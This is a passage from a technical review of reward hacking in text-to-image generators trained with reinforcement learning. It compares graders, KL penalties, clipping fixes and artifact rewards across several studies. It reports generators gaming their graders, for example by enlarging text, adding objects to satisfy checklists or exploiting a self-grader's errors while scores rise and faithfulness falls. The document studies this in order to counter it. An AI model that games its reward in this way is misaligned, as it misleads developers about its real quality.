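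The errors were in details, such as a cat facing the viewer instead of the window, or a white truck that became a van. When raters judged the frozen version's image less faithful, they cited an action or pose 41 percent of the time, a spatial relation 33 percent, the setting 29 percent, and the wrong kind of object only 11 percent. Vision-language models often misjudge actions and relations, so the generator lost faithfulness largely where a grader was least likely to detect it.

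A control experiment makes it unlikely that just any self-made reward would have had this effect. Chen and Pan rewarded the generator for images from which it could easily remove added noise. The variety of its images fell to about 60% of the original level, but its GenEval score changed by at most 0.3 points.

### How the grader lost touch with the images

Chen and Pan tracked the graders with a fixed set of 300 prompts, each with one matching and one mismatched image. The frozen grader scored the matching image higher 81.2 percent of the time, and this figure stayed constant because the grader's weights never changed. The shared grader's accuracy fell to 63.0 percent. It did worst on near misses, where its accuracy was 58.5 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

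The frozen grader deteriorated in another way. Chen and Pan compared its scores with those of a panel of three outside preference models (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward). The rank correlation was 0.76 on the untrained generator's images but 0.18 on the images it made at the end of training. A developer who kept checking the grader on only the original test images would have missed this drop.

Some of that drop would occur even with a harmless grader, because once training has pushed every image's score up, the small differences that remain correlate less well with any other measure. The drops in GenEval scores and human ratings show that the lost agreement did damage.

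Updating the grader on its own judgments of the new images, including its mistakes, didn't lastingly restore agreement. Over five rounds of training, agreement recovered briefly after each update, but the peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. Chen and Pan tried seven strengths with the shared grader.

| Penalty strength β | Rise in the generator's own score | Change in the outside panel's score |
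|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.89 | −1.19 |
| 0.3 | 2.39 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | −0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | −0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | −0.07 |

In the invented case, a moderate KL penalty left the generator much better than before training. Here the panel's score fell at every penalty strength, and a stronger penalty reduced the damage only by reducing all learning. One reason is that the faulty images were, by Chen and Pan's measurements, typical of what the original generator produced, so a penalty on unlikely images did little to discourage them. The experiment didn't include a frozen grader, though, so a KL penalty might still work better when the grader stays fixed.

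### Repair with a few outside scores

Chen and Pan's repair still gets most of its reward from the generator's own language model. The grader's weights follow the generator's for the first 250 steps and are then frozen. Sharing weights had widened the gap between the generator's own score and the panel's, and in their tests the repair removed 89 percent of that increase. The panel's score still fell because the generator kept exploiting the frozen grader.

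Two further changes address that. The grader scores each image at four levels of added noise, including none, and adds up the scores, so an image has to score well at all four levels. The outside panel scores about one image in 16, and its scores replace the generator's own for those images.

A small program selects which images the panel sees. For every image, it compares the fixed grader's score with the score the current weights would give. When the gaps are large, in about a quarter of the steps, it sends the panel the 3 images out of 12 whose scores have risen most, so the panel sees about one image in 16 overall. The program then uses the panel's scores to estimate how much a given gap overstates an image's quality, and corrects the other nine scores accordingly.

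The next table shows GenEval and DPG-Bench scores for Scale-RAE and Show-o2, a generator with a different design. Neither benchmark was used in training.

| Source of the reward | Scale-RAE: GenEval / DPG-Bench | Show-o2: GenEval / DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.5 / 76.9 | 73.0 / 85.0 |
| Own grader, fixed after 250 steps | 44.9 / 74.5 | 69.4 / 82.1 |
| Outside panel for every image | 51.5 / 77.8 | 74.3 / 85.2 |
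| Qwen2.5-VL-7B for every image | 56.0 / 79.0 | 76.8 / 85.9 |
| Own grader, panel for 1 in 16 | 54.4 / 78.3 | 75.5 / 85.5 |
| Full repair, panel for 1 in 16 | 60.2 / 81.3 | 79.2 / 86.5 |

The full repair beat every alternative on both generators. For Scale-RAE, it took 2.9 seconds per training step, compared with 10.4 seconds when Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored every image. Human raters judged the repaired generator more faithful than the Qwen-trained one in 61 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. They didn't compare it with the untrained generator, so the evidence that it improved on that generator comes only from the two benchmarks.

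More outside scoring didn't always help. Without the noise levels and the selection program, Scale-RAE's GenEval score was 54.4 when the panel scored 1 image in 16, 53.1 at 1 in 4 and 51.5 when it scored every image. The panel's score rose most when it scored every image, by 1.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 at 1 in 16. The generator had evidently begun to raise the panel's score in ways that didn't improve its GenEval score. Using two imperfect sources may have worked better than using either alone because an image that exploits one often gains little from the other.

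### Why some runs improved faithfulness and others didn't

Chen and Pan's comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B helps most to explain the difference. They asked Qwen the same kind of question about the whole prompt as they asked Scale-RAE's own language model, and used the same training method. The GenEval score rose by 6.5 points with Qwen as grader and fell with the generator's own language model. So asking a single question about the whole prompt can't be what caused the self-graded runs to fail, even though question lists did better than ratings in *AlphaGRPO*.

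Qwen may just be a more accurate grader. Scale-RAE's language model preferred the wrong image in almost a fifth of the test pairs, some of which contained only noise or an obvious mismatch. A model that grades its own images may also repeat the mistakes it made when generating them. If it misinterprets "behind", it could draw the bench in the wrong place and then grade the image as correct. Huang and colleagues show something similar with BAGEL, which answered that its own picture of a hand, scissors and their shadow was correct, but found the misplaced shadow when told that the picture contained a mistake. To separate the two explanations, Chen and Pan would need to test an outside grader that is no more accurate than the generator's own, which they didn't do.

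The KL penalty doesn't explain the pattern, since *AlphaGRPO*, the FLUX.1-dev runs in *Arena-T2I Hard* and the repaired version of Scale-RAE all improved without one. The amount of training is harder to rule out. Each of Chen and Pan's failed runs used only 24,000 images, while a full run in the October study used 172,800. But the number of images is a poor measure of how much a generator has changed. Chen and Pan measured a KL divergence of about 12 from the original generator, roughly what picking the best of half a million images would produce. Without the same measurement for the successful runs, it is unclear whether those generators had better graders or stopped sooner.

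The choice of which results to report also favors success. Ban and colleagues picked the best of five checkpoints, which would hide a later decline. Chen and Pan evaluated every run at step 2,000, whatever its state. A better average doesn't rule out gaming on particular prompts, as the toy horse shows. The October study's generators won more comparisons than the untrained model even while adding objects to satisfy the checklist, and a person had to look at the pictures to notice.

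## Training on detectors, text readers and preference models

Much of the best-measured gaming comes from generators trained on automatic rewards other than question-answering scores. These rewards come from object detectors that count and locate things, text readers that transcribe the words in an image, and preference models that predict which picture people would choose. The training methods are the same as for question-answering scores and use only a number from the grader. Findings about the training, such as how a KL penalty works and what happens to parts of an image that the reward ignores, therefore also apply to question-answering scores.

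The specific exploits carry over less well. A text reader works best on large, straight letters, so a generator trained on it learns to enlarge the text. A question-answering score that included questions about the scenery would fall once the letters covered it. Preference models reward beauty as well as faithfulness, so a generator can raise its score with prettier pictures that follow the prompt no better.

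Training can make generated images less faithful, less realistic or less varied. Studies of reward hacking often count all three problems together, although a faithfulness score is meant to measure only faithfulness.

### Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards in separate experiments. One reward used GenEval's object detector. For prompts that asked for a number of objects, it was

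r = 1 − |detected number − requested number| / requested number

so three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. For colors and positions, the generator earned part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right color or position.

The second experiment asked for signs with particular words, and a text reader transcribed the result. The reward was

r = max(1 − edits / length, 0)

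where "edits" is the smallest number of character changes that turns the transcription into the requested text, and "length" is the number of characters requested. *DualHeads* (2026) uses a more lenient version that gives full marks if the requested text appears anywhere in the transcription, so extra text costs nothing. The third reward was PickScore.

The table compares training with and without a KL penalty. The last three columns come from DrawBench prompts. DeQA measures visible distortion and damage to textures, and UnifiedReward is a vision-language model trained to rate images.

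| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
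| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Training on the detector or the text reader damaged the images unless a penalty was included. The penalty preserved image quality, and the generator still reached almost the same trained score. This may be because, under the reweighting formula derived earlier, the relative odds of equally scored images stay unchanged. Many detailed pictures of four giraffes earn the full reward, so a generator can reach that reward and keep its detail. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favors a detailed picture over a flat one.

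The penalty helped Chen and Pan's self-graded generator much less. It discourages images that the original generator was unlikely to make, such as flat drawings from Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the faulty images in Chen and Pan's experiment were typical of their original generator. Liu and colleagues also found that the penalty was not equivalent to stopping training early, although it was in Gao and colleagues' language models. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

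Part of the gain on GenEval was real. The generator had trained on prompts for two to four objects, but its accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark, its scores rose from 0.29 to 0.54 for positions in the picture and from 0.59 to 0.68 for counts. Its texture score fell from 0.73 to 0.72.

The 0.95 on GenEval is harder to interpret, because the detector rejects many correct pictures from strong generators. The generator had probably also learned to draw objects in ways that the detector recognizes. Later methods score higher, and *PromptRL* (2026) reports 0.97 on GenEval and 0.98 on a text-reading test.

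### What people thought of a 0.95 text-reading score

In *GDRO*, Wang and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with their own training method on FLUX.1-dev. GDRO trains on images made and scored in advance, 16 per prompt. It uses the reweighting formula in reverse, so an image gets a high implied score if the trained generator is more likely than the original to make it. GDRO adjusts the generator's weights until these implied scores favor the same images as the real scores. An extra term keeps the best image in each group from becoming less likely. Because GDRO makes no new images during training, it reached a text-reading score of 0.87 in half the computing time Flow-GRPO needed.

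Wang and colleagues then showed 21 people 20 sets of four images, one from each generator. For each set, people chose a winner for text accuracy, for match to the prompt and for general quality. They could also declare a tie among the trained generators.

| Generator | Text-reading score | Most accurate text | Best match to the prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
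| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among trained generators | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

People usually saw no difference in text accuracy between generators that scored 0.87 and 0.95. But the generator with the highest score won the fewest votes for matching the prompt, well behind the untrained one. Training had improved the text, since the untrained generator almost never won on text accuracy, but it made the images match the rest of the prompt less well. In one example, the text became a giant banner that replaced the map it belonged on.

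Between the earlier and later Flow-GRPO versions, the score rose while the images matched the prompts less well, which fits the definition of gaming. But the study covered only 20 prompts, and its designers trained the Flow-GRPO versions themselves to compare with their own method. People also picked one winner out of four images, so the percentages don't show how often the untrained model's image would win a one-on-one comparison.

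This can also happen when the text reader gives correct text a low score. In another example, GDRO produced legible, correct text that was slanted, and the text reader scored it only 0.50. Flow-GRPO straightened and enlarged the text, which raised the score to 1.0 but crowded out other details. A question-answering grader that wrongly rejects correct images could distort training in the same way, by rewarding the correct images that are easiest to recognize.

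### GDRO's corrected score

Wang and colleagues wanted a measure that would fall when a generator damaged its images to please the text reader. Their corrected score is

corrected score = r × (û − 3) + 0.2

where r is the trained score and û is the average of UnifiedReward's ratings for alignment with the prompt, coherence and style, each from 1 to 5. They subtract 3 because the average usually lies between 3 and 4, and add 0.2 only to make the charts easier to draw.

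For the earlier Flow-GRPO version, r was 0.87 and û was 3.40, which gives a corrected score of 0.55. For the later version, r was 0.95 and û was 3.29, which gives 0.48. Subtracting 3 makes the formula sensitive to small changes in û. Between the two versions, û fell by 3 percent, but û − 3 fell by 26 percent.

For GenEval, they left the alignment rating out of the average because it rose as the images lost detail. The rating rose from 3.30 for the untrained generator to 3.45 for the most heavily trained one, while coherence and style both declined. A prompt such as "a photo of two trains" doesn't specify any scenery, so a plain picture of two trains still satisfies it. Most of the damage in that experiment was therefore to realism rather than faithfulness.

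The corrected score can show that a run has passed its best point, but it doesn't reliably show whether training helped at all. The later Flow-GRPO version scores higher (0.48) than the untrained generator (0.45), although people preferred the untrained generator on both match and quality. UnifiedReward's alignment rating was also slightly higher for the earlier Flow-GRPO version than for the untrained generator, and people disagreed with that too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't precisely quantify reward hacking.

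They also found that the best penalty strength depends on the task. In text training with a weak penalty, the score quickly rose to about 0.85, but the corrected score soon dropped. Doubling the penalty prevented the drop. On GenEval the weaker penalty worked better, perhaps because moving or adding objects requires larger changes to an image than correcting letters. An even weaker penalty made the GenEval run collapse.

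### When clipping stops working

Flow-GRPO's second safeguard is clipping. For each denoising step, the method divides the step's probability under the new weights by its probability under the weights that made the image. Raising this ratio above 1 + ε for a well-rewarded image, or lowering it below 1 − ε for a poorly rewarded one, brings no extra gain, where ε is a small number.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that the upper limit had stopped working. In a one-dimensional version of their derivation,

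log(ratio) = −d²/2 − d × z

where z is the random noise added at the step, with an average of zero, and d is how far the new weights have shifted the step's predicted result, in units of that noise. The second term averages out to zero, but the first is negative whenever the weights have changed. The ratios therefore tend to fall below 1, and well-rewarded images rarely reach the upper limit. In a Flow-GRPO run, the researchers found that no updates reached it at any step. Many reached the lower limit, but only at the final step.

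GRPO-Guard removes the −d²/2 term and rescales the ratio so that the same limits work for every step. It also evens out how much different steps influence the weights. Previously, that influence varied by a factor of about 20.

The next table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained without a KL penalty. The independent average combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with the untrained generator's score set to 1.

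| Training reward | Method | Trained score | GenEval | Independent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| GenEval | GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Text | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Text | GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.1 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| PickScore | GRPO-Guard | 23.3 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

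Training on the text reader with Flow-GRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52. The generator got better at text and worse at drawing the right objects, which agrees with the votes in the GDRO study. GRPO-Guard reached almost the same text score with no such loss. Both runs used the same text reader, so much of the damage came from how Flow-GRPO updated the weights, in addition to any flaw in the reward. When a generator trained on a question-answering score gets worse, the training method may likewise be part of the cause, along with the grader.

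Even with better clipping, the independent average fell to 0.89 after GenEval training, and Wang and colleagues say that their method can't eliminate gaming that comes from flaws in the reward model itself. The independent average consists entirely of automatic scores that reflect general appeal as well as faithfulness. People compared 100 pairs of images and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard for image quality and overall. They also judged how well the images matched the prompt, but the researchers don't claim a clear lead on that measure.

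### Four rewards for one generator

Hong and colleagues compared four reward setups on Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images. They trained versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters for about 3,000 steps. The first setup used HPS, a model of human preference, and the second used an object detector called Grounding DINO. The third used an alignment judge, a vision-language model trained to decide whether an image matches its prompt. This judge is the most similar of these rewards to VQAScore because its score comes from the probabilities of its answer words. The fourth setup combined HPS with the detector.

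Each reward mainly improved its own score and closely related ones. Training on the detector or the alignment judge lowered scores for beauty and human preference. Training on HPS raised the beauty score but lowered the detector and judge scores. That run's results began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. VQAScore, which none of the runs used as a reward, didn't rise consistently in any of them.

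HPS also led to images with garish colors, while the detector and the judge led to simple scenes with the objects in the center. All four setups produced misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and bodies that merged with other objects.

Results are more favorable on WISE, an outside benchmark graded by GPT-4o. Its prompts require some knowledge, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which should produce mooncakes. Its consistency score measures whether the image shows what the prompt means.

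| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| Alignment judge | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

Training on the alignment judge gave the smaller generator the largest gain in consistency, from 0.242 to 0.321. The larger generator gained only 0.008. On another benchmark, graded by two specially trained models, training on the judge also improved the match to the prompt, from 0.506 to 0.542 for the small generator and from 0.542 to 0.556 for the large one. VQAScore stayed flat, which is a reason for caution, but training on the judge probably improved faithfulness a little.

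GPT-4o also rated the small generator's images as more realistic after training on any of the rewards. Either the images had improved overall despite the artifacts, or GPT-4o often overlooked the artifacts. Hong and colleagues describe the results as pervasive reward hacking, but the evidence for a loss of realism is less consistent than that description suggests.

### Clean and flawed images with the same score

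To find out which graders notice artifacts, Hong and colleagues put together 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, but only one contained artifacts.

| Grader | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
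| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic model | 84 | 0 | 118 |

The alignment judge gave both images the same score in 149 pairs. Many of these ties may be correct. If the prompt asks for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, and both images show them, a faithfulness grader should score the images equally even if the chair in one has a twisted leg. HPS did only slightly better than chance, which is a worse failure than the ties because HPS is meant to predict human preference.

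A tie doesn't push training toward or away from the flawed image, so artifacts can spread as a side effect of changes that the judge does reward.

Some ties hid faithfulness errors. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", the detector gave both images full marks and the alignment judge gave both zero, so at least one grader was wrong about whether they matched the prompt. Using both graders as rewards could help in such a case, because an image that satisfies only one wouldn't get the full reward.

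### A detector for artifacts

Hong and colleagues built an extra reward, ArtifactReward, to supply what the others lacked. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no":

ArtifactReward = P("No") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Hong and colleagues used about 200 labeled images to improve the wording of the question they gave a vision-language model, without training the model. They started with "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" A language model wrote new versions based on the images that the vision-language model misjudged with this wording. A program kept the versions that gave the correct answers the highest probability, then repeated the process. One resulting version that they report directs attention to lighting, object placement and blending errors and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

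ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and the flawed one higher in 39. If those pairs overlap with the images used to develop the wording, this result overstates its accuracy.

The table shows what happened on WISE when they added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
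| HPS | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.445 → 0.447 | 0.517 → 0.630 |
| Alignment judge | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.442 → 0.467 | 0.580 → 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 |

Realism improved in every case, and by much more than consistency did, as one would expect from a reward that never receives the prompt. Consistency may have improved slightly because objects are easier to recognize once they have the right shape. With HPS, the small generator's beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colors became less exaggerated.

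Hong and colleagues also report large gains in "faithfulness" on the EvalAlign benchmark. The score for the small generator trained on the alignment judge rose from 0.76 to 0.91. But this score partly measures how well an image agrees with reality, so the increase may mostly reflect realism.

Models grade all these benchmarks. ArtifactReward also relies on a vision-language model's answer to a yes/no question, so a generator could learn to make artifacts that the model misses instead of avoiding artifacts.

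### Preference models can lower faithfulness

Training on HPS raised consistency for the small version of Janus-Pro and lowered it for the large one. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between a weak and a strong generator.

| Generator | Measure | Untrained | Trained on HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GenEval | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| FLUX | GenEval | 0.66 | 0.56 |
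| Janus-Pro 1B | WISE consistency | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | WISE consistency | 0.43 | 0.42 |

This may be because a weak generator often misses the main subject, which people dislike, so it can increase its reward more by following the prompt. A strong generator already includes the subject and has more to gain from polish. Four cases can't establish this rule, and the last difference is small, but they do show that a gain on one generator may not carry over to a better one.

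Xue and colleagues also describe images from HPS training as "oily". Adding CLIPScore as a second reward made them look more natural and raised FLUX's GenEval score to 0.69, slightly above where it started. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that FLUX's GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.52 after training on HPS with either DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO. Adding CLIPScore raised it to 0.58 with DanceGRPO and 0.64 with Flow-GRPO, still below the original score.

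Newer preference models have the same problem. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image from a model trained with HPSv3 as its reward that scores high but breaks specific requirements in its prompt. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference model alone, the reward kept rising while image quality leveled off and then declined. Ideogram 4 did even worse. After Ban and colleagues trained it on their own preference model, plus a text-reading reward meant to protect its lettering, it won 27 percent of comparisons with the untrained version when judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 29 percent when judged by GPT-5.4.

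Adding more rewards does not always help. Ban and colleagues also tested an existing five-stage recipe that combined PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with GenEval's detector added in one stage and a text reader in another. The resulting version of FLUX.2-dev won 29 percent of its comparisons when judged by Gemini and 40 percent when judged by GPT-5.4. In their own recipe, which also includes yes/no questions, training the preference model on about 5.6 million human votes instead of 10,000 raised the win rate from 54 to 64 percent. These win rates also measure overall preference, not faithfulness alone.

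### Loss of variety

Scores for single images can completely miss a loss of variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, every quality measure in their table rose, but the images converged on one style and different random seeds produced nearly identical pictures. Adding the penalty prevented this and lowered PickScore by 0.1 points. The GRPO-Guard study found nearly identical faces after the same kind of training, although the independent average had risen to 1.16.

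Chen and colleagues measured the loss with 3,200 prompts that ask for different faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones. After Flow-GRPO training on HPS, FLUX's score for covering the requested styles fell from 0.18 to 0.04, and its score for variation in tone from 0.41 to 0.17. The faces also became more alike.

They traced the problem to a built-in bias in HPS toward smooth, glossy images. HPS compares an image's vector with the prompt's vector, much as CLIPScore does. To fix the problem, they first learned a fixed shift in the prompt's vector while keeping the generator unchanged, then used the shifted vector to calculate the reward during training. This raised the style score to 0.25, above the untrained generator's, and GenEval fell less, from 0.66 to 0.64.

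Some of the loss of variety they measured is also a loss of faithfulness. If a prompt asks for a black-and-white photograph and the generator returns its usual glossy color picture, the output is less varied because the generator ignored the prompt. A question such as "Is the photograph black and white?" would catch that. If the prompt leaves the style open, the same glossy picture can be faithful, and a developer would have to compare many images to notice that they all look alike.

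## Experiments with graders designed to resist gaming

Chen and colleagues could correct HPS because they had already traced its bias toward glossy images. A developer usually doesn't know a grader's errors in advance, so researchers have also tried designs that should leave fewer errors to exploit. Sparse scores from an outside panel, KL penalties, ArtifactReward and answer agreement each help with part of the problem. Researchers have also enlarged the reward model, replaced it with a fixed program, retrained it along with the generator, added a second judge or kept changing the prompts.

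The most informative test of a new grader is to train a generator on it for a long time and then have people judge how faithful the images are to their prompts, but few experiments do both.

### Larger reward models

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each model receives a prompt, a set of criteria and two images, and answers whether one image is better than the other. The reward is the model's probability of answering "yes", as in VQAScore, except that the question compares two images. The criteria include whether the objects, written text, style and surroundings match the prompt. Before training the generator, the researchers had it produce up to 16 images per prompt and used the reward model to pick the best for the comparison.

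They then used the reward model's gradients to train two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. Human evaluators checked whether the trained generators' images showed the main elements of 240 prompts. In the table, "accuracy" is how often the reward model agreed with people's choices between images from outside its training data.

| Reward model | Accuracy | FLUX.1-dev, human score | Seedream 3.0, human score |
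|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Every reward model raised faithfulness, and the largest raised it most on both generators. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models remain more reliable under optimization. GenEval scores, which come from an object detector, also rose, from 0.66 to 0.75 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.69 to 0.79 for Seedream. Training the reward model on written explanations also raised Seedream's human score from 81.6 to 83.6, while comparing against the worst of the 16 pictures instead of the best lowered the score from 83.6 to 80.6.

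Wu and colleagues measured gaming indirectly, by how much the reward varied within a window of 1,000 training steps. With the small reward models, the variation almost disappeared late in training, which they interpret as a sign that the generator had collapsed into uniform, high-scoring images. With the 26-billion-parameter reward model, the reward kept varying, and they conclude that this model resists gaming.

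But variation in the reward doesn't show whether the images match their prompts. It would also disappear if the generator learned to follow every prompt, and it can persist while a generator exploits the grader on only some prompts. In the invented training case, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.034 when 83 percent of the output is correct and 0.039 when only 25 percent is, so the worse generator would appear slightly safer by this measure.

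The human scores are better evidence. Even with the smallest reward model, none fell below the untrained generator's score. Seedream's run with that model came closest to gaming, since the reward kept rising while the human score gained only 0.8 points. But each run has only one human score, which isn't enough to tell whether faithfulness had peaked earlier.

### Rewards computed from pixels

A larger model makes fewer errors, but it still makes some. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids learned graders by restricting the prompts to scenes of circles, squares and triangles in eight colors on a plain background. A typical prompt specifies a purple circle below a yellow square and no other colored objects. To write a prompt, a program arranges some shapes, lists statements that are true of the arrangement, and selects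 a few of them. This guarantees that an image can satisfy the whole prompt.

The checker sorts an image's pixels by color, joins neighboring pixels of the same color into objects, and classifies each object's shape from its outline. A short function then tests each requirement and gives partial credit. For "left of", the credit is

min(1, max(0, d / m))

where d is how far the center of the second group lies to the right of the first, and m is the distance needed for a full pass.

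Extra objects also lower the reward, though they usually don't lower DSG or Soft-TIFA scores. If the prompt asks for three shapes and the image contains a fourth, the reward can't exceed two thirds. On the hardest version of this benchmark, seven commercial generators on average failed the check for extra objects on more than half of the prompts.

A fixed program can still be wrong. People made 3,947 judgments to help set its thresholds, such as where orange ends and red begins. In a later audit, the checker's verdicts matched a human annotator's on 89.4 percent of 508 single requirements. Li and colleagues then used the audit to adjust the program, and the final version matches 94.7 percent of the same labels, which probably overstates its accuracy on new images. The audit included optimized images, because two of its four generators had been trained on earlier versions of the reward. But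 the published figures pool all four generators, so readers can't tell whether the checker was less accurate on images from the trained ones.

Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and a KL penalty to test whether training on shapes helps with ordinary prompts. Each run used 2.3 million images, about 13 times as many as a full run in Ban and colleagues' October study. The easy scenes specify color, shape and count, plus at most one other kind of requirement, while the harder ones combine several. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on GenEval 2's question-answering reward.

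| Training | Shape tasks solved | GenEval | GenEval 2 | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Easy shape scenes | 28% | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Harder shape scenes | 47% | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| GenEval 2 questions | 4% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| GenEval 2 questions and easy scenes | 22% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The first column of results comes from the same checker that supplied the reward, so the other three columns are a better test. Although one generator was trained only on easy scenes of colored shapes, it scored higher on GenEval than the generator trained on GenEval 2's questions, mainly in positions and counts. Its score rose much less on GenEval 2, whose prompts include materials, verbs and up to ten atoms.

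People also preferred this generator to the untrained one in 71.6 percent of comparisons on 160 ordinary prompts. These votes and the GenEval results make it likely that the generator really improved.

The shapes affected the generator's style. For one ordinary prompt it drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, and two automatic scores for visual appeal fell slightly. Flat color is easier to classify for a checker that sorts pixels by color, and it might also be easier for GenEval's detector, so part of the GenEval gain may come from the change in style.

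Adding GenEval 2's questions restored the shading. In 58.6 percent of comparisons, people preferred the generator trained on both rewards to the one trained on the questions alone. Each prompt still had only one grader, so mixing the rewards didn't stop the generator from exploiting that grader. The benefit probably came from skills that carried over between the two kinds of prompt.

### Graders that learn during training

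A generator trained against a fixed grader has unlimited time to find the grader's errors. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) presents Adv-GRPO, which combines the group comparisons of Flow-GRPO with adversarial training. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's images from a set of reference images, while the generator learns to fool it. If the generator starts to write "sixx ttutttas" above its turtles, the discriminator can learn that such labels mark an image as generated, and the trick stops earning a reward.

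Chen and Pan's grader also changed during training, but it learned from its own judgments, including the wrong ones. A discriminator has more reliable labels, because the source of each image is known. But those labels record only whether an image was generated, not whether it matches the prompt. A realistic picture of five turtles may look just like a reference image even though the prompt asked for six. The discriminator would learn to reject that picture only if it also received the prompt and was penalized for accepting mismatches. A perfectly faithful picture from the generator is still labeled "generated", so the discriminator may learn to mark it down for its style.

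A grader that changes during training also makes progress harder to track. The same image can score 0.8 early in training and 0.4 later, after the discriminator has improved. The reward curve is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness, and the developer needs an independent grader even more than usual.

### Discounting uncertain scores

The survey by Liu and colleagues lists GARDO, a method meant to train diffusion models without reward hacking. One way to attempt this is to rely less on uncertain scores. A developer could estimate the uncertainty by scoring slightly shifted copies of an image, or by scoring the image with several models, and then lower the reward or strengthen the KL penalty where the scores differ.

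This should work well against lucky scores, such as those that depend on a shift of two pixels, but do little against consistent errors, which training tends to amplify. A vision-language model that accepts the solid toy horse may accept it with high confidence in every copy of the image.

### A second judge for the same questions

Checking with another model can at least reveal errors that only the first one makes. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to evaluate a training method called Hindsight Twins. A critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, identifies what is wrong in an image and writes a more detailed prompt, leaving a gap where the error occurred. If the user asked for four brown monkeys and the image has three, software fills the gap once with "four" and once with "three". The generator then learns from the difference between its responses to the two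 prompts. Any scenery the critic added is in both prompts, so its effect should cancel out.

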